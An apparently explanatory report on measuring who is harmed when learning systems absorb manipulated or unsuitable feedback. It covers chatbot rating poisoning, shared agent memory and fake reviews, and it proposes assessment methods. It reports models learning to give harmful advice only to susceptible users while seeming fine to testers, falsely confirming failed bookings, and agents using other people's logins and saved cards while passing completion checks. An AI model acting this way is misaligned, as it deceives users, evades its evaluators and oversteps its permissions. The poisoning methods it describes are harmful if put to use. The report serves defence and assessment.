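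Estimates for small groups also have wider margins of error. If 200 of 2,000 users are worse off, the true rate is probably between 9% and 11% (a 95% confidence interval). If 2 of 20 are worse off, the observed rate is also 10%, but the interval is about 1% to 32%. Even if none of the 20 is worse off, the true rate could be as high as 14%. An assessor should report such a group as uncertain rather than unharmed, and try to find more members or combine results from several weeks. Measuring the same 20 people repeatedly shows more precisely how they fared, but reveals little about other members of the group.

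Checking many groups also creates false alarms. With 40 groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two will appear harmed even if none is. Assessors should therefore state how many groups they tested, including those that showed no loss. For each group, they should report the average loss per member, its margin of error and the group's share of the total harm. In the face-classification experiment, the targeted clusters had the highest average loss per member, but everyone else together bore most of the total harm.

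## Assessing chatbots and agents that learn from their users

A recommender chooses from a fixed catalogue, so an assessor can compare every user's list with the baseline. People may ask a chatbot anything, so the assessor can't compare every possible answer and first has to work out which questions the false signals could have affected. That depends on whether the system stores what it learns in shared weights or in shared memory.

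### False facts in shared weights

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with an ordinary account could plant false facts in a chatbot. Such a user can send messages and give the replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't write training examples. However, the user can often lead the model into stating something false and then approve the reply. If the company trains on that approval, the model may repeat the false statement to other people who ask about the subject.

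The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They trained it on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 (10%) carried the manipulator's ratings and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then had it choose between true and false statements. Before the manipulation, in 5% of trials, the model chose the false statement that an invented animal was real. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65% of trials, depending on how the manipulator had worded the messages. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. In a similar test with code, the rate at which the model chose an insecure program over an equally good secure one rose to 53%.

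People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. Given open-ended requests instead, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its programs, but it hardly ever stated the false facts, even when manipulated ratings made up 40% of the training data. In a preliminary test with 5,000 manipulated ratings out of 10,000, it stated them in 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can strengthen a habit the model already has more easily than it can override facts the model has learned. If so, bad coding habits are a more realistic danger than invented facts.

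The study's highest success rates come from a test in which the researchers used privileged access to put the false examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of trials and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. General scores also held steady in the tests limited to what an ordinary account can do.

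A general test can't reveal this kind of damage, because it contains few or no questions on the planted subject. Suppose one question in 5,000 is about that subject, and the model now gets all of those questions wrong. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points, but everyone who asks about the subject gets a false answer. The people who bear this target damage might be investors who ask about a share index and sell, or developers who ask for a program that connects to a bank.

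When a chatbot writes insecure code, the harm can also reach people who have never used the chatbot. The program works, so the developer may not notice that it doesn't verify the server's identity. An eavesdropper could then steal data belonging to the developer's customers. An assessor who counts only the chatbot's users would miss those customers.

Adding ordinary feedback gave little protection. With 100 manipulated ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think the manipulated ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other matters and so don't counteract them. The contamination rate was about 1% overall but probably close to 100% for the subject of the false news. Similarly, in matrix factorisation, hundreds of genuine ratings from other groups failed to protect the targeted group.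 Sincere ratings of answers about the same news might have protected the model, but the experiment doesn't show how many would be needed.

The study covers two invented animals, four false news stories and one coding flaw. A second training method, DPO, produced much weaker effects, with reported rates of 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in open answers. Each training example includes a message, a reply and a rating but doesn't identify the account, so the researchers could not test Bursztein's 2018 recommendation to limit how much feedback one account may supply. They also did not measure losses by user group or effects in a deployed product, whose owner may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't see. The results show that ordinary ratings can plant false content, but not how many people any real chatbot has misled this way.

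### Harm to susceptible users without a manipulator

Feedback can harm a few people badly even when it contains no false signals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users, none of whom was trying to corrupt the system. In each round, the users talked to the current model, the researchers selected the conversations that users rated best and worst, and the model learned to imitate the best and avoid the worst.

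In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. Susceptible users approved when the model encouraged the harmful choice, while others preferred honest advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It could tell the two groups apart because it had notes on each user's character, like a chatbot's memory of past conversations.

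In one example, two versions of a chef called Mateo send the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. The notes describe one as independent and the other as gullible. The model praises the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offers to help him explore its causes. It tells the gullible one that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong. Testers who are not susceptible would get no such warning from a model that misleads only susceptible users, because it would treat the testers well. If 2% of conversations are with susceptible users, an auditor who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. User ratings would not reveal the problem either, because training raises approval even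 among the people the model misleads. The assessor therefore has to judge the advice by some other standard.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on these tests as it had before training. Williams and colleagues then added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model's behaviour towards susceptible users improved little, but its test scores got better, so an operator who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

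Another safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This filter reduced the harm in some settings, but in another it changed the kind of harm. When a booking system failed, a model trained on approval alone learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking. A user who was falsely told they had a booking will find out and complain, but one who was persuaded to skip a film festival may never realise that the booking had failed.

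Language models simulated all the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose the 2% figure, so it doesn't estimate how many real people are susceptible. The notes also gave the model an unusually clear cue about which users were susceptible. In further tests with subtler cues, half the users were susceptible, and the model was sometimes slightly worse at telling them from the others. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small group of real users gives this kind of feedback.

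Harm depends on what a person asks about in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, whereas here it depends on who is asking. A manipulator might try to combine the two by using accounts that pose as a particular kind of person and approve of bad advice. Neither group of researchers tested this, but the possibility is a reason to check how a chatbot treats different kinds of users even when its answers look correct on average.

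### How shared memory passes on one user's instructions

When an agent's memory is shared between users, one user's interactions can lead it to harm another, even if the model isn't trained any further. After a job, the agent records the request, its solution and perhaps a lesson in a memory entry. When someone brings a new task, it retrieves the entries that seem most relevant and puts them in its prompt. It reuses what they contain, for example by copying part of an old program.

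Harm therefore falls mainly on people whose tasks resemble the stored entry. For a given user:

chance of harm = chance of retrieving the entry × chance that the entry then spoils the result

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the second of these chances using only sincere entries. In its main example, a hospital worker asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets the wrong number, because the agent applies the earlier definition without saying so.

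The researchers wrote 34 such local instructions. Some redefined a word, some changed how the agent processed data (for instance, by rounding costs), and others changed its working method. They paired each instruction with up to three related tasks that the agent had completed correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. Two of the datasets were hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU, which an agent searched by writing programs. The third was a simulated workspace on the messaging service Slack, where the agent could see the full history of everyone's requests. The table shows how often the stored instruction changed the later user's result, with and without an automatic step that removed personal instructions before storage:

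| Setting | Results changed | Results changed after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning the stored material worked well in the workspace, where that material was conversation. In the hospital systems, cleaning removed the written instruction but left the saved program that carried it out, so the agent copied the program and still followed the instruction. Instructions about working methods were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program.

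Yang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that each instruction could spoil, so these percentages don't mean that most users of a shared agent get wrong results. If a stored instruction could spoil only 1% of an organisation's tasks, a 60% rate would mean that 0.6% of all tasks went wrong. The people who regularly do that kind of task would bear nearly all of the loss.

The harm also varied in seriousness. In the workspace, one user's preference led the agent to add an unwanted "action item" to another person's summary. Another stored instruction led it to post a survey in the wrong channel, which halved the number of people it reached. The percentages count such cases equally. Users who got no answer at least knew that something had failed, but they made up only 2% of the failures before cleaning in the eICU data. The other 98% were wrong answers that looked normal. In MIMIC-III, the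 agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, because the copied instruction more often broke the program.

All these entries were sincere, so an assessor should not conclude that a shared entry was written to manipulate just because it harmed someone.

### Other people's preferences and passwords

Sharing also has benefits, which an assessor must weigh against these losses. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that learned only from their own user with agents that also learned from other users' experience. On web-browsing tasks, sharing raised the success rate of individual steps by 4.1 percentage points when users had no experience with the website. The gain was 1.3 points when about half the tasks involved a website the user had experience with, and sharing made almost no difference (−0.1 points) when nearly all did.

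Newcomers thus gain the most, but they also depend most on the quality of other people's entries. When the human demonstrations behind the stored experience were replaced with the agent's own attempts, some of which had failed, success fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it, leaving the two versions almost level. This test involved no manipulators, but false entries would probably also hurt newcomers most, since the agent can draw on an experienced user's own history instead.

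The best-performing design shared procedures and kept preferences private. A shared entry might be an instruction to check which class a traveller prefers, which the agent would then look up in that traveller's own memory. In another version, the agent could retrieve everyone's preferences. The prompt included a label showing whose preference each one was and an instruction to put the current user first. Even so, one agent ordered a hot milk tea for a person who liked extra ice, because someone else had ordered it hot. Another bought a business-class ticket to Seoul for a traveller who should have had economy.

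The researchers looked for such mistakes in failed tasks where the agent had seen another user's preferences. They confirmed mistakes in 3.5% of these failures on shopping and travel tasks and 3.4% on coding tasks. One model, Gemma, had a rate of 10.7% on coding tasks. Its average coding score was 50.1 out of 100 when it could retrieve everyone's preferences and 57.6 when it shared only procedures. The true rates among these failures may be higher, because a case counted only if a language model judged it to be misuse three times in a row, and nobody checked the cases the first screening passed over. As a share of all tasks, the rates would be lower.

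In these examples, the person making the request is harmed. With passwords, the harm can instead fall on the person whose login is in the memory. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users and working accounts. When all users' logins were in one store, the agent retrieved somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed, but it seldom used one. In two sets of 60 tasks, one model never acted in another person's account in the first set and did so three times in the second.

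The danger rose sharply when the current user's password was missing and the memory presented another person's password as theirs. In a test of this situation, each of seven models used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs and changed something in that account in 4 to 15 of them. One model bought earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine of the simulation's checks for task completion. In 29 runs, agents passed the checks while using someone else's account. An operator who measured only whether the requester's task succeeded would have counted these runs as successes.

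Two changes prevented most of the misuse. In the two models tested, adding the current user's own password to the memory cut misuse from 31 runs to one or none. Across all the models, naming the owner of each stored login cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. But when the researchers labeled a password with the wrong owner, two models used that password in 13 to 32 of 35 runs. A manipulator who could change the ownership labels might undo the protection, so the labels should come from the login system and never from a user's message.

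A stricter measure is to keep other people's entries out of the prompt. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic users in which separate stores, an ownership filter and a check on the retrieved text each stopped one user's entries from reaching another. Letting the model decide what each user may see is less reliable. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) found in *PiSAs* that even leading models often failed to restrict information to the users entitled to see it. But a filter that blocks everything written by others also removes the benefit newcomers get from sharing.

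### Poisoned experience

Manipulators can exploit the way agents turn individual cases into general lessons. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who gives an agent problems with correct but unusual solutions. The agent wrongly concludes that the unusual method is a general rule and stores it in shared memory. Later users with ordinary problems get the wrong method. A fact-checker may find nothing to reject, because each original case is correct.

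The table compares accuracy without memory, with honest learning and with manipulated learning, for agents built on two OpenAI models:

| Agent and task | No memory | Honest learning | Manipulated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 90.6% | 92.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 83.7% | 85.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o, tool use | 93.0% | 99.1% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
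| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4, tool use | 98.3% | 100% | 96.5% |

In mathematics, learning without manipulation raised the GPT-4o agent's accuracy by 2.3 points, while manipulation lowered it by 54.3 points from that higher level. Users of the manipulated agent would have been much better off with one that learned nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable, but the table supports this only for mathematics, since the GPT-5.4 agent lost less than the GPT-4o agent in medicine and tool use. The two agents also ran on different software, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

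Accuracy doesn't measure all of the harm. Manipulation more than doubled the average number of steps in the tool-use tasks, from 1.2 to 2.8 for GPT-4o and from 1.3 to 3.1 for GPT-5.4. Even people who got the right result would have waited longer and perhaps paid more.

A planted rule about mathematics won't necessarily affect a user who asks only about medicine. But an over-general rule can affect far more people than a single false fact, since it may apply to every ordinary problem of a certain kind. The assessor should therefore check both how widely the agent will apply a stored rule and whether the rule was correct in the case that produced it.

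### Limiting each lesson to its proper scope

A lesson's scope is the set of people and tasks it should apply to. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, proposes that writing a lesson to shared memory should never silently widen its scope. Under this rule, the hospital worker's definition of "last year" would apply only to that worker or project unless someone deliberately approved it for everyone.

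*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to model weights. Its system, SLIFT, splits a user's message into separate points and sorts them into three classes. Suppose someone asks for a short explanation, then replies that a fact is wrong, that a comparison with a kitchen would help, and that they would also like a poem. Every good answer to the original request needs the factual correction, so the correction changes the model's default behaviour. The kitchen comparison suits only some situations, so a separate component learns when to suggest such things. The request for a poem isn't about improving the explanation, so the system doesn't learn from it.

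This should keep many personal preferences from becoming everybody's default. It offers less protection against lies, because the system sorts each point by its relation to the task without independently checking whether it is true. A false "correction" that the model accepts could enter the class with the widest reach. False feedback can also do harm when its scope is narrow. If the system wrongly learns that a certain kind of person wants bad advice, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, fewer people are harmed but the harm is harder to find.

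### An assessment procedure

To check shared weights for manipulation, an assessor can begin by listing topics where a few accounts supplied much of the recent feedback, where the model's answers have changed most, or where errors could do serious harm, such as medicine, money and computer security. The list should also include some topics picked at random, in case the manipulator chose one that these criteria miss. The assessor then puts the same questions to the current model and to a baseline trained without the suspect feedback.

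An assessor needs only a few questions per topic if the damage is large. If false answers rise from 5% to 51%, as they did for the invented animal, the baseline will give about one false answer to 20 questions and the manipulated model about ten. Finding the right topic is much harder than measuring the damage. The questions should include open ones and practical tasks, because a model that picks a false statement from a pair may never produce it unprompted.

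The assessor can test by user type with matched pairs like the two Mateos, in which the message stays the same and only the stored notes or one personal detail changes. That detail might be age, experience, dialect, signs of distress or a tendency to agree. Each group needs its own test, because a random sample of 500 users would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 2% of users. If the profiles are invented, the assessor doesn't have to read real people's private conversations, though real complaints and interviews can show which profiles are worth inventing.

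Someone other than the simulated user must judge the replies, and that judge must know what the user needs. *Sell Me This Stock* tested financial-advice agents with manipulated market data. The usual quality scores hardly changed, but the recommendations failed to match the user's risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns. These agents had not learned anything false from users, but a test that ignores the user's circumstances would miss harm from false feedback in the same way.

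Shared memory is easier to test because the assessor can delete an entry without retraining anything. For each new or suspicious entry, they can find the tasks most likely to retrieve it, then run each task several times with the entry and several times without it to allow for chance. They should record separately whether the agent retrieved the entry, whether it acted on the entry and whether anything changed as a result. They should also check the accounts of the people who supplied the entries, since those people can lose money or privacy even when the requester's task succeeds.

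Next, the assessor should compare three versions of the system: one that doesn't learn, one that learns separately for each user, and one that shares what it learns. For each user u:

benefit of sharing for u = Q(u) with sharing − Q(u) with separate learning

A negative result means that sharing harms that user, whether because of manipulators or because other people's sincere lessons don't suit them. Rerunning the shared version without the suspect signals helps separate the two causes. The assessor should report results for newcomers and experienced users separately. If experienced users gain nothing, the operator can stop using shared entries for tasks where they have their own history. Newcomers may still need the shared entries, so quality checks matter most for them.

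The assessor should repeat these tests after each update. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, the assessor would run about 34 rounds a week. Most of the testing must therefore be automatic, with people examining the answers that change. Shared memory can change after every task, so it also needs checks between releases. Some test questions should stay secret, or a manipulator could avoid them.

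Operators should compare each new version with both the previous version and an older one they trust. If the share of false answers on a topic rises by one percentage point in each of 30 updates, each increase may be too small to distinguish from chance, but people who ask about that topic will end up getting 30 more false answers in every hundred.

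## Costing fake reviews for buyers and honest sellers

Fake reviews make it possible to express the harm from manipulation in money. A buyer pays a known price, experts can test the product, and researchers can ask what it would be worth to someone who knew the test results. If "value" means the most that a fully informed buyer would pay, then:

loss = (value − price) of the product chosen without fake reviews − (value − price) of the product chosen with them

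Suppose Ana would have paid $26 for an honestly reviewed blender worth $32 to her, but fake reviews lead her to pay $25 for one worth $15. She misses a gain of $6 and loses $10, so the fake reviews cost her $16. We can't convert the errors that researchers measured in recommenders trained on Yelp and Amazon ratings into money this way, because nobody knows which errors changed a purchase.

### An experiment with 10,000 shoppers

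In February 2020, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had a representative sample of 10,000 UK adults shop on an imitation of Amazon (*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, 2023). Each person picked headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners, then chose one of five products at the same price (£25, £50 or £150, depending on the category). The consumer organisation Which? had named one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", and rated the other three in between. Participants did not see these verdicts. Ten participants, drawn at random, received the product they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to choose well.

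The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the site. To value the choices, they gave a separate sample of 1,000 adults full information about the products, including the test scores, and asked what each product was worth to them. The rules rewarded truthful answers.

| What people saw for the "Don't Buy" product | Share who chose it | Average loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews | 10.5% | – |
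| Inflated star rating | 16.3% | £2.78 |
| Inflated rating and fake written reviews | 23.1% | £7.16 |
| Inflated rating and clumsy fake reviews | 21.5% | £6.18 |
| Inflated rating, fake reviews and the site's endorsement | 24.8% | £7.17 |
| The same, with a warning banner on the site | 18.9% | £4.15 |

The loss from inflated star ratings alone could be due to chance. Clumsy fake reviews did almost as much damage as the better ones, even though some of their writers admitted being offered money and others described a face cream instead of the product on sale.

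Without fake reviews, people chose products worth £58.85 on average. The £7.16 loss is 12% of that, which the researchers express as 12 cents per dollar spent, although nobody actually paid anything. The loss was about 9% of the average list price of about £81.

Most people lost nothing. Inflated ratings and fake written reviews together raised the share choosing the bad product by 12.6 percentage points, or about one person in eight. If those people bore the whole loss, they lost about £57 each. The average loss of £13.40 for vacuum cleaners works out at about £74 for each person misled, and the average of £1.38 for headphones at about £13. Fake reviews misled a larger share of people choosing vacuum cleaners (18%) than headphones (11%), so a higher price did not make people more careful.

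Honest sellers lost too. The share of people choosing the "Best Buy" product fell from 28.3% to 23.1%, so its seller would have lost nearly a fifth of its sales.

### Which buyers lost more

Frequent shoppers were easier to mislead. Among people who used Amazon more than once a month, fake ratings and reviews raised the share choosing the bad product from 9.2% to 25.5%. Among less frequent users, it rose from 12.5% to 19.6%. Frequent users finished the task about 30 seconds sooner and relied more on star ratings and reviews, habits that seem to work only when the reviews are genuine.

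About a fifth of participants said they did not trust Amazon's reviews. When these people saw inflated ratings and fake written reviews, 16% chose the bad product, compared with 25% of those who trusted reviews. It is unclear whether they also lost less money. Akesson and colleagues put the loss at 8 cents per dollar for distrustful people and 13 cents for the rest, but their published regression shows almost no difference, with a wide margin of error. That regression also seems to count people who saw fake reviews with the warning banner among those who saw no fake reviews, which would make the effect of fake reviews look too small for everyone.

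The banner warned that some reviews might be fake and gave tips for spotting them. The researchers estimate that it cut the loss by 44%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to almost 90%. The effect did not differ significantly by age, education, income, trust or frequency of Amazon use. The banner moved people mainly from the bad product to middling ones, and did not help the seller of the best one.

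The 12% figure is not an estimate for online shopping in general, because every page with fake reviews offered a very poor product at the same price as better ones. Shoppers also had to buy something, and sellers could not change their prices in response.

### Which products buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) concludes that the products Amazon sellers promoted with fake reviews were mostly of low quality and that the reviews deceived buyers. The reviews would do less harm if they mostly helped good new products get noticed. The researchers observed private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, who buy the product, post a five-star review and then get a refund from the seller. The products varied widely, and some already had many reviews and high ratings. When sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star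 reviews rose.

Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, report that products with fake reviews had a median price of $24. The typical one had been on sale for 156 days, compared with 466 days for products in the same search results. Beauty, health and household goods were the most common categories.

The cost of fake reviews helps explain who buys them. For each review, the seller gives away one unit and pays Amazon's commission, sales tax and a payment fee. Gandhi and Hollenbeck calculate that a seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover this outlay on a $25 product that costs $15 to make, and 8.1 if the product costs $20 to make. Attacking a rival with fake reviews is less attractive, because the attacker must pay the full price of the rival's product and gains only some of the customers the rival loses. Fake reviews on Amazon therefore harm honest sellers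 mainly by promoting their competitors, and seldom by attacking the honest sellers' own products.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews can also harm people who never see one. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) distinguish two effects in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. Misinformation makes a poor product look good, so people buy it. Mistrust makes shoppers discount even honest ratings, so they may pass over a good product.

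The model assumes that shoppers adjust what they see for the chance that it is false:

expected quality = chance of fakery × quality expected if the reviews are fake + chance of honesty × quality the rating suggests

Suppose a rating suggests that 90% of buyers were happy with a blender. A shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller bought reviews, in which case only 60% of buyers were really happy. She therefore expects that 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 90 = 78% of buyers were happy. She undervalues the blender by 12 percentage points if the seller is honest and overvalues it by 18 if the seller bought reviews.

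The researchers measured these suspicions by paying 401 Amazon shoppers for accurate guesses. On average, the shoppers put the chance that a product had fake reviews at 42% for products that had bought reviews and 39% for products that had not, so they could hardly tell the two groups apart. Letting another 100 people read the reviews did not help. Yet the products differed a great deal in quality, with genuine reviewers giving five stars 41% of the time to products that bought reviews and 64% of the time to the others. The shoppers guessed that, on average, 38% of the reviews were fake for products that buy them. If that is right and every fake review gives five stars, the average dishonest product gets five stars in 38 + 0.62 × 41 = 63% of its reviews, almost the same as the average honest one.

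The researchers then estimated how demand responds to price and expected quality, using data on about 1,500 products that had bought reviews and their close competitors. They simulated the market with and without each effect and let sellers adjust their prices. An earlier version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), gives totals for the products in the simulation. Each figure below is the change, in millions of dollars, from a market with no fake reviews and full trust:

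| | Misinformation only | Mistrust only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gains from their purchases | −1.26 | +0.24 | −1.08 |
| Honest sellers' profits | −2.76 | −1.51 | −4.27 |
| Dishonest sellers' profits | +4.08 | −0.48 | +3.74 |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.13 | −0.33 | −0.18 |

Honest sellers lost about four times as much as buyers. Their profits fell by 5% and sales by 4.1%, while dishonest sellers' profits rose by 28% and sales by 25.4%. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* gives slightly larger changes in sales for the 2025 version, a fall of 4.4% and a rise of 27.2%. The article also reports that mistrust hurts honest sellers more than the fake reviews themselves do, but in the 2024 figures the fake reviews did more harm.

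Buyers lost about 21 cents per item sold, though the 2024 text gives 24 cents in one place and 15 in another. The buyers who were misled lost far more each. In a simulation with misinformation but fixed prices, only buyers who changed their purchase could lose anything. Dishonest sellers gained about 203,000 sales and buyers lost $1.16 million, or roughly $6 per extra sale.

Price changes caused smaller gains and losses for everyone else. With both effects present, the median dishonest seller charged 23 cents more, which hurt people who would have bought its product anyway. The median honest seller charged 6 cents less, which helped its remaining customers at the seller's expense.

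According to the 2024 text, Amazon earns slightly more with fake reviews, but the table in that version shows a loss of about 1% of revenue, and the 2025 version also concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Still, Amazon gains from removing them only if shoppers notice and regain their trust, so it has little incentive to remove them quietly. If it deleted every fake review but shoppers stayed suspicious, the market would move from the last column to the "mistrust only" column. Buyers would gain $1.3 million and honest sellers $2.8 million, while Amazon would lose another $0.15 million.

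### Why mistrust costs buyers so little

A seller whose blender has 4.8 stars can normally charge more than a rival with 4.2. If shoppers doubt both ratings, the two blenders look more alike, and a small price cut wins over more customers. Both sellers therefore have a reason to charge less.

In the 2024 simulation, mistrust alone cost buyers $0.07 million when prices were fixed. When sellers could adjust their prices, buyers had a net gain of $0.24 million, although average prices fell by only 4 cents for honest products and 10 cents for dishonest ones. These small cuts were enough because the loss from mistrust was also small. Mistrust mostly moved buyers to products that were nearly as good, whereas misinformation made bad products look better than good ones.

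The result has changed between versions. Mistrust alone raised buyers' gains by 0.4% in the 2023 version and 0.15% in the 2024 version, while the 2025 version reports only that price competition "largely offset" the harm. The effect on buyers is small in all three, but it is uncertain whether they gain or lose.

The cost estimate also depends on how well the model predicts prices. In the 2023 estimates, a 1% price rise reduced sales of the median product by only 0.96%. Its seller could earn more by charging more, which doesn't fit the model's assumption that sellers already charge the most profitable price. The 2024 figure of 1.4% is more plausible, but the change shows how uncertain the estimated price responses are.

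A more serious limitation is that the model keeps the same sellers and products throughout. An honest seller who can't earn a higher price for a better blender may make a cheaper one or leave the market. A laboratory experiment by Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues suggests that such responses matter. When participants lacked confidence in reviews, they traded less, quality fell, and buyers and sellers together gained less from trade. The model's small loss from mistrust is therefore best read as a short-term estimate.

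The model also assumes all shoppers are equally suspicious. In *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, Knapp uses a theoretical model and finds that raising awareness of fake reviews has opposite effects on naive and aware buyers, so an average across both groups could hide a loss to one of them.

### When software summarises the reviews

Since August 2023, Amazon has shown AI-written summaries above its customer reviews. The system finds the keywords that reviewers mention most often, determines whether the reviews containing them are positive, and writes a short paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords do not affect the summary.

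Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in a preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, that this method favours fakes. People paid to praise a product they barely know tend to list the same general merits, while real customers describe their own experiences. Fake reviews contained an average of 0.40 mentions of the keywords Amazon displayed, compared with 0.21 for authentic reviews. At those rates, if 20 of a product's 100 reviews are fake, they make up 20% of a simple average rating but supply 8 of about 25 keyword mentions, or 32%.

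Products that were likely to have fake reviews received more positive summaries than other products with similar ratings. Another version of the paper, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, reports that the differences between the two groups' summaries disappeared among expensive products, where faking costs more. This supports the explanation that fake reviews made the summaries more positive, but does not prove it, because the researchers inferred which products had fake reviews from a commercial website's grades and from who sold the products.

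After Amazon introduced the summaries, sales ranks improved by about 20% for products with suspicious reviews and worsened by about 10% for products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews. But the researchers chose products that appeared in popular searches in September 2025, so the sample may include suspicious products that rose after 2023 and miss those that failed. They did not estimate how much money buyers lost.

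### From reviews to systems that learn

Ratings already influence people who never read a review, because Amazon uses them in ranking its search results (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021, *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work*). The experimental site also sorted products by star rating, so inflated ratings moved the bad product up the page. The results can't show how much of the ratings' effect came from that higher position. In the simulation by Gandhi and colleagues, a product's position depended on its sales and reviews over the previous two weeks. A fake review could therefore raise sales, which improved the product's position and raised sales again. A recommender that learns from purchases can spread harm in the same way.

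The method for costing fake reviews also applies to systems that continually learn from users. An assessor can randomly show volunteers the output of either the manipulated system or an unmanipulated baseline, let them choose, and ask a fully informed group what the choices are worth. The assessor should also count the losses of honest producers, such as restaurants, app developers and authors whose work the manipulated system recommends less often. These producers may not use the system, so a survey of its users would miss them. Their loss is the profit on the extra sales they would have made under the baseline. The assessor should report this loss separately from dishonest producers' gains.

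Scepticism is less likely to protect people from a manipulated learning system than from fake reviews. A shopper can compare a product's reviews, notice odd wording and discount its rating. Someone who receives a ranked list or a chatbot's answer sees only the result, and may not know that the system learned from false signals. They can distrust all of its outputs but can't tell which ones to doubt. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a warning would cut the harm by 44%, as it did where people could inspect the reviews.

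Lower prices may not compensate chatbot users for mistrust either. A chatbot's answers usually have no individual prices, so a person who ignores correct advice about a medicine because other answers were false doesn't get a lower price in return.

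## Finding who meets manipulated search results

Fake reviews mislead people who are already looking at a product. Manipulated search results reach people earlier, and who sees them depends on what each person types. "Search spam" can mean publishing pages made to rank well, for example by building networks of sites that link to one another. It can also mean click manipulation, in which accounts or programs search for a phrase and click on a chosen result so that it looks more useful than it is. Published pages change which results the search engine can choose from, but only click manipulation directly corrupts continual learning from users, by changing how the engine chooses.

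### What a search engine learns from clicks

The best public evidence that a major search engine learns this way comes from an antitrust case. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of user data. Microsoft's Bing would need over 17 years to collect as much. According to the court's 2025 opinion on remedies, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, such data include which link a person clicks, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they come back from the page.

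The case was about competition, so these findings show that false clicks could affect Google's rankings, not that they have. The comparison with Bing also suggests that smaller search engines are more exposed. If Google collects about 16 times as much data, the same number of false clicks would have about 16 times as much effect on Bing, provided both engines use clicks the same way and filter false ones equally well.

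### The same 100 false clicks on two queries

The difference between two queries on the same engine can be far greater. Suppose a poor page on a popular query with 100,000 genuine clicks receives 100 false clicks, and a poor page on a rare query with 50 genuine clicks also receives 100. On both queries, the best page has 60% of the genuine clicks and the poor page has 2%.

| | Popular query | Rare query |
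|---|---|---|
| Genuine clicks | 100,000 | 50 |
| Contamination rate after 100 false clicks | 0.1% | 67% |
| Best page's share of clicks | 60% → 59.9% | 60% → 20% |
| Promoted page's share of clicks | 2% → 2.1% | 2% → 67% |

An engine that ranked pages only by their share of clicks would now put the poor page first for the rare query and leave the results for the popular query unchanged. Real engines also use other signals and try to discard false clicks, so their rankings would change less.

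The damage on the rare query also lasts. Suppose the 50 genuine clicks took a month to arrive, and later searchers divide their clicks as before. The poor page leads by 71 clicks and the best page closes that gap by 29 each month, so the best page returns to first place only in the third month. Recovery may take longer, because people tend to click on whichever result comes first.

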